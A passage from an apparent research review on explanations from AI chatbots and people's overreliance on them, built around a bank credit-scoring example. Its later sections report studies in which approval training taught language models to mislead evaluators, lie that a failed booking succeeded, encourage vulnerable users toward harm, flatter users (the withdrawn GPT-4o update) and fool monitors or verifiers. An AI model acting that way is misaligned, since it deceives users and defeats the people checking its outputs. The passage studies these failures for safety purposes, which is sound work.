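| Wrong advice that he follows (30 cases) | 16 | 22 |

The chatbot raises the user's accuracy by six points, but he also follows more of the wrong advice. He switches to the model's answer twice as often with the chatbot, and a third of his switches are mistakes with or without it. The extra switching helps only while the model is usually right. If the model were right only half the time and his habits stayed the same, he would be right in 60% of cases without the chatbot and 59% with it.

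### A dashboard, a menu and a language model

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran this kind of experiment on a task much like the officer's. Their 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy from 11 facts such as income and loan amount. The researchers picked cases so that the model was right about seven applicants and wrong about three. Everyone decided first, saw the model's prediction, and decided again. Participants belonged to one of five groups:

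- The control group saw only the prediction.
- The dashboard group could open five types of explanation in tabs, including feature importance, a counterfactual, and a tool for changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model.
- The menu group got the same explanations from a chatbot that they operated with buttons and drop-down lists.
- The reminder group used the menu chatbot with an addition, which compared the model's reasons with the three facts the participant had relied on in the first decision.
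- The language model group typed questions to GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and put the results into prose.

| Average | Control | Dashboard | Menu | Reminder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the model's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
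| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. The menu chatbot was about as bad as the dashboard, so putting explanations into a dialogue added little harm by itself, but the language model was significantly worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting every prediction.

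There were only three wrong predictions, so each person's self-reliance score is based on at most three decisions. The language model group was also a follow-up that He and colleagues had not preregistered, so the comparison with that group is less secure than the others.

The hypothesis tests don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface improved understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard, menu and reminder groups. To test understanding, the researchers compared the three facts that participants said had driven their own decisions with the model's feature importance ranking. Language model users scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations, although they had called up feature importance more often than the menu and reminder groups.

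This is an odd test of understanding, because an officer who understood the model but disagreed with it would name different facts and score badly. That may be why people with high scores were more likely to agree with the model (r = 0.47) and less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong (r = −0.30).

Trust ratings would not have shown which design was riskiest. The dashboard, menu and reminder groups rated the model as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, with no significant difference among the three. Language model users tended to report slightly less trust than those three groups but gave up right answers most often. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on advice.

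People who rated the explanations as clearer were less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong (r = −0.24) and were no more accurate overall. Ratings of usefulness showed a similar pattern (r = −0.30). Both correlations are weak, and they arise partly because people who generally trust automated systems gave higher ratings and also deferred more. After a rough adjustment for general trust, using the published correlations, the correlation for clarity is still about −0.18. A chatbot that stopped whenever someone called its explanation clear would therefore tend to stop with people who were slightly more likely to follow the model's mistakes.

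He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the language model group differed from the menu group in several ways. People in the language model group could ask anything, and some asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. They may have treated the reply as a second opinion, even though the chatbot was drawing on the model whose prediction they were supposed to be checking. A group that read the language model's prose but couldn't reply would help separate the effect of fluent writing from that of conversation.

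*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 57 people who checked security alerts about drones. However, the averages, standard deviations and test statistics for all four of its reliance measures match those of He and colleagues to every printed digit. Different people doing a different task would be extremely unlikely to produce identical figures, so the paper can't count as independent evidence.

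People may resist wrong advice better when they have seen the model fail. Kruschel and colleagues warned participants that their bicycle-rental model was inaccurate, then let them see it fail on half the practice cases. Those participants later outperformed the model, with or without a chatbot. The two experiments differ too much to show that the practice was the reason, but a bank could easily show its officers some of the model's past mistakes before they start using it.

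### Why explanations raise acceptance

Researchers saw the same problem with fixed explanations before language models were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on three sets of tasks. The advice improved people's decisions, but explaining it did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the pair working together, so anything that made people defer more would raise their accuracy.

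*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an improvement of this kind can mislead. When participants got advice broken down by type of input, along with explanations, the share of advice they handled correctly rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct, so a design could raise the share handled correctly just by getting people to reject less advice.

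*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that explanations written by language models increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model, and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Links increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

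Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A feedback loop depends on those questions to reveal errors, so a persuasive first answer can end the conversation before the user discovers a mistake.

Dialogue could also help people notice errors. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people question ChatGPT over several turns, and found that participants took contradictions as a sign of unreliability. In the main experiment, people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, although only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. A longer conversation gives a language model more chances to contradict itself. However, language models often change their answers when challenged, including correct ones, so a user who notices a contradiction has reason to check the answer but still doesn't know which version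 is right.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that mentions the applicant's £4,000 debt could help the officer catch an outdated record, because he can check the debt in seconds, but no explanation of the model lets him check as easily whether she will repay.

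### Honest and deceptive explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people can recognise a false explanation by its quality. In the study, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants also got an explanation. Roughly half of the feedback was deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true.

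GPT-3, an early language model, wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline, and the researchers kept only relevant explanations that they had checked. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes the pair written for a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had not mentioned such an event. The deceptive one was that it had announced a national bus tour for an abortion campaign.

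Wrong labels did harm, and deceptive explanations added a smaller amount. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and concluded that deceptive explanations were more persuasive. This may be partly because the ratings could move further in the deceptive direction. Someone who correctly suspects that a headline is false and rates it 1.5 can lower that rating by only 0.5 after an honest explanation, but can raise it by up to 3.5 after a deceptive one. The result shows that people didn't reliably see through deceptive explanations, but not that deceptive explanations are more persuasive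 than honest ones when both could change ratings by the same amount.

The researchers then looked at logical validity, which means that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. The bus tour explanation seems to fail this test, because an organisation could announce a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. The study contained roughly equal numbers of each, so valid explanations probably added about 0.5 points to the label's effect, and invalid ones about 0.15. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

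Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. That might help in the bus tour example, but it wouldn't protect the credit applicant. A chatbot could tell her that the model lowers scores for short credit histories, that hers is short, and that this lowered her score. That argument is valid, but its premise about the model is false, and she can't check it. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking didn't significantly protect participants either, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

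Participants read one explanation per headline and couldn't question it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conversation would have exposed the deception or made it more convincing. GPT-3 was also following instructions to argue for the wrong answer, but a model trained on people's approval can become convincing without them.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making people consider why the advice might be wrong or commit to an answer before they see it. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices in which three such designs made people consider explanations more carefully and reduced overreliance, but participants found them more demanding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since the designs that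 reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs were particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

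To measure overreliance, He and colleagues had every participant commit to an answer first. Those who then used the language model kept only 11% of their right answers when the model was wrong. Committing first may have helped somewhat, which the experiment can't show because every group did it, but it didn't prevent overreliance. Officers who see the model's recommendation before forming a view might defer to it even more.

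The reminder group tested a think-first design within a dialogue. When participants opened the feature importance chart, for instance, the chatbot told them how the facts they had relied on ranked in the model, then offered to show how one of them affected predictions in general. Trust and appropriate reliance did not differ significantly between this group and the one with the ordinary menu chatbot. Reminder users kept slightly more of their right answers (26% compared with 23%) but also switched less often when the model was right (52% compared with 60%).

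The reminders may have been too weak a challenge. They showed participants where their reasoning differed from the model's, but included no argument that the model might be wrong. An officer who learns that he gave income more weight than the model did could easily think the mistake was his.

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested an assistant built on a language model that discussed graduate admissions cases with participants. Participants gave their own views, and the assistant identified where they disagreed with the AI, discussed those points with them, and could change its suggestion in response. The results suggest that participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately, but the study was exploratory.

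Another approach is to replace some explanations with questions. In earlier research that Danry and colleagues summarise, a system turned the information behind its judgment into a question for the user. People then recognised logically flawed statements better than with explanations from a system that was always right. Before telling the officer how the model treats utilisation, the chatbot could ask him whether a customer who uses 80% of her limits and has never missed a payment is likely to default. To test whether this helps, the bank would need to include cases that the model gets wrong, and count both the right answers he keeps and the good advice he turns down.

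## What happens when explanations are selected or trained for approval

Danry and colleagues had to instruct GPT-3 to write deceptive explanations, but a chatbot can also leave people with false explanations without being told to. This happens if it keeps revising until the user approves, and users approve its false explanations more readily than its true ones.

### Selection within one conversation

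Suppose the bank's chatbot writes a new explanation each time a customer says she doesn't understand, and each one has a 20% chance of being wrong. The wrong ones tend to be simpler, so customers accept 90% of them but only 50% of the right ones. Of 100 customers, 20 get a wrong explanation first, and 18 accept it. The other 80 get a right one, and 40 accept it. Of the 42 customers who ask again, 40 have rejected a right explanation, and a fifth of the new explanations they get will be wrong.

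If the chatbot continues until everyone has accepted something, the share of customers who end up with a wrong explanation is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

If the system had given each customer one explanation and stopped, 20% of customers would have been left with a wrong one. If customers accepted 50% of the wrong explanations and 90% of the right ones, the loop would lower that share to 12%. If they accepted both kinds equally often, it would stay at 20% however many rounds they went through. Whether the loop helps or harms therefore depends on which kind of explanation customers accept more often.

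A more accurate chatbot does less harm, but the effect remains. If only 5% of its attempts were wrong and customers again preferred the wrong ones, 9% of customers would end up with a wrong explanation.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be wrong, but the chatbot can use a complaint to improve its next attempt. Suppose it halves its error rate to 10% after the first attempt. Then 25% of customers still end up with a wrong explanation, more than if it had never revised. A complaint can also make the next attempt worse. When the applicant objects that she has never missed a payment, the chatbot might drop the true reason and look for one she finds easier to believe. If later attempts were wrong 40% of the time, 41% of customers would end up with a wrong explanation.

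Customers may well prefer the wrong explanations. A language model writing freely can fit its reasons to whatever the customer has said, and Mathur and Desai warn that this kind of fluency can encourage too much trust. In tests for *HIVE* (2021), a framework for evaluating explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. An explanation can faithfully describe why a model went wrong, so this figure is not an acceptance rate for false explanations. The effect of revising explanations until customers accept them also depends on how often customers accept false explanations compared with faithful ones. The bank could find out by sampling accepted and rejected explanations and checking both sets against its model.

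### Why approval rewards agreement

Selection can also work across many users, as when Vázquez and colleagues' COMPASS favours styles that earlier users accepted, or across a whole research field. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Persuasive explanations needn't be dishonest. For example, a designer who cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it has made it more persuasive in this sense.

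Herman is concerned about researchers who judge explanations by people's reactions. People understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher by fitting them more closely and the model less closely. Researchers publish the methods that score best and others copy them, so a field can gradually move towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it.

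One of Herman's proposals is to write this pull into a formula, so that designers can control it. The formula penalises an explanation for differing from what the user expects. A number C, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty according to how far she trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the bank adds this to a penalty for differing from its model:

penalty = (model's score − explanation's score)² + C × (expected score − explanation's score)²

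At 70% utilisation, the applicant expects a score of 41 and the model gives 38. The explanation with the smallest penalty gives 39 when C is 0.5 and 38 when C is 0. Ratings could also shift an explanation towards her mistake, but nobody would have chosen the size of that shift, whereas someone has to set C.

Herman argues this but does not test it in an experiment. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability research, repeats the warning and recommends letting users see more detailed and complete descriptions, even if these are harder to follow. A dialogue can provide such descriptions, but only to users who ask for them.

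A trained model could go further and learn to predict what its judge would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan and carrying out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must have worked out that this would happen. Its owners could therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

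People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those:

- **The direct translator** reports what the system has worked out.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the person would be right, but differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when the owners most need an honest answer. Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people label 100 cases and get 5 wrong, the direct translator matches 95 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 100.

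An explainer trained on customers' approval can tell an applicant how the model scored her, or give her whatever reason she would find believable. Both earn her approval when the true reason is believable, but only the second does when it isn't.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if people label every case correctly, an honest reporter and a human simulator both fit the labels perfectly, so the labels don't guarantee an honest reporter. They don't claim that training would always produce a human simulator. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, on the theory that a human simulator ignores much of what the system knows. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the footage. Similarly, a chatbot could give each customer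 a different plausible reason, and seem to respond to her case, without consulting the bank's model.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Approval training means training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

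In one task, a language model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two automatic judges, one built from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other from data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two chatbots. In another task, the researchers rewarded a model for writing short programs that passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark, because a pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with simple tests.

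People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

| | Questions, judge trained on similar arguments | Questions, judge trained on Chatbot Arena | Programs |
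|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how many answers people approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct. When the judge was trained on similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance, although the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. Their mistakes rose much more than their approvals, so they must also have rejected more correct answers, which greater leniency alone would not explain.

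The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, they noticed the model sometimes defending one option at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. This training reduced contradictions, which Kim and colleagues' participants had treated as a warning sign.

After training, the programs were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

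Three minutes isn't long enough to read most of the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. People with more time might have caught more errors. The models were also small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. But the evaluators had the passage or the program in front of them, whereas the credit applicant can't inspect the bank's model.

### Simulated users who preferred a lie

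Companies can collect thumbs-up ratings from users for free, but they have to pay evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on such user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

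In one setting, the user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The false claim is an unfaithful explanation of what the assistant did, and the assistant learned to make it because telling the truth led to worse ratings.

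Average ratings and general tests can miss this kind of problem. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers described 2% of the users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them reward encouragement to do it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery or agreement meant to please the user) were no different from the original model's. If a bank's chatbot misled 2% of customers in this way, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing every conversation with a misled customer.

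The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. Asking such a chatbot why it gave a piece of advice would therefore be a poor way to find out how training had affected it.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward a lie or harmful encouragement. They also call one of their four settings unrealistic. But they do show that training can produce this behaviour even when only a small minority of simulated users reward it. They found similar effects in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

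### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training for approval can improve explanations if approval counts only when the answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

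The researchers then tried to make the solutions easier to check. They aimed for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the model solves every problem correctly, and a weaker model, the verifier, accepts the solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind as the solver could produce.

Each round first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the solver in two roles. The solver was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier was trained on both kinds of solution.

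Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, if and only if a solver and verifier with both properties exist. Language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers looked for approximate versions of the properties.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, far more of the solutions were correct than before training, and people could check them just as well. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

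The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the solver's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and when it was as large as the solver, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

They also tried rewarding the solver only for the verifier's approval, which is closer to training a chatbot on user satisfaction. In early rounds, the solver learned to get high scores with wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool. But in a pilot study with some design flaws, the researchers found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

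A solution that people can check isn't necessarily a faithful explanation. Kirchner and colleagues wanted readers to be able to verify an answer, regardless of how the model had found it. That is enough for a maths problem, but the credit applicant wants to know why the bank's model gave her 38, and she wouldn't learn that from a sound argument that she is a risky borrower.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

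A problem with approval training reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version's responses were too sycophantic. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

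OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

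OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem. It is still evidence that ratings can contribute to such a problem in a widely used product, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down their role.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision. If training on ratings makes a model more agreeable, a trial that measures whether users like it is unlikely to reveal the fault.

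The case concerned flattery in general, not only in explanations. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Neither account reports whether the model's explanations became less accurate.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This added weight might reduce flattery, which people may tire of, but someone who never discovers that an explanation is false can stay satisfied with it indefinitely.

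### Keeping the facts fixed

Herman also proposes producing an explanation in two steps. Designers first make it as faithful as its format allows, measuring its faithfulness against the model without asking users. They adapt it to the reader only after this step. In the bank's case, the chatbot would vary only the wording of a computed result.

Suppose rewording introduces a mistake in 2% of attempts, and customers still accept 90% of the wrong explanations and 50% of the right ones. Then 3.5% of customers end up with a wrong explanation, compared with 31% when the chatbot makes up a new reason each time. Selection still nearly doubles the error rate, but the rate starts much lower, at 2%.

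Rewording can still drop information, but the bank could limit this by listing facts that every version must contain, such as the input that lowered the score most.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar separation for language models. One model would reason in whatever way gave the most accurate answers, and another would turn that reasoning into something people could check. This might reduce the legibility tax, but they did not test it. The second model would also need supervision, since it could write a convincing justification that had little to do with the original reasoning.

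### Checking each revision

The chatbot could also check every draft against the bank's model before showing it to the customer. If the chatbot wrote that the applicant's short credit history had lowered her score, a program could look up that factor's contribution, find that it was +3, and reject the draft. Suppose this check catches 80% of wrong drafts and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. With the original error and acceptance rates, the share of customers who end up with a wrong explanation would fall from 31% to 9%.

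A program can check whether a number is correct more easily than it can detect a misleading impression. Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. They also mixed in ordinary safety training data. Even at 75% of the total, this did little to reduce harmful replies from the therapy chatbot, but it made the chatbot look safer on standard tests.

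Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed code by examining the internal activity of their program-writing model, but their detector did little better than chance. They had adapted it from a method that was almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A detector that works on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that approval training has made convincing.

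If a check never changes, training can also produce explanations that exploit its weaknesses. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the verifier became harder to fool because each round's training included the wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers. Whenever a false explanation gets past the bank's checker, the bank could similarly add it to the examples used to train and test the checker.

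### Rewarding what users can do

Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than under approval training. But the reward didn't depend on how well the model argued for its answers, and on the reading questions, people often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. Rewarding correctness can prevent some misleading answers without producing good explanations, as the unreadable maths solutions also showed.

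An explainer's reward could instead depend on what the user can do afterwards. The bank could give a customer a simulation test and reward the explainer if the customer predicted the score correctly, whether or not she liked the explanation. The applicant's explanation would then have received no reward for the case at 70% utilisation.

The explainer would learn to exploit weaknesses in this reward too. It could give customers the answers to likely test questions, so the bank would have to choose the test cases after the explanation was complete. It could also teach a false rule that usually works, such as blaming short credit histories. The bank could expose this by including test cases of customers with short histories and low balances.

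None of these three training experiments rewarded a model for how well people did on a test after reading its explanation. They support the idea only indirectly. Rewarding correct answers made the answers less misleading, and rewarding answers that were both correct and convincing to a weaker checker kept them readable. The bank would also need many test results to train an explainer, and most customers don't want to take a test. It could pay a separate group to take the tests during training, then occasionally ask customers questions to check that the explainer still works.
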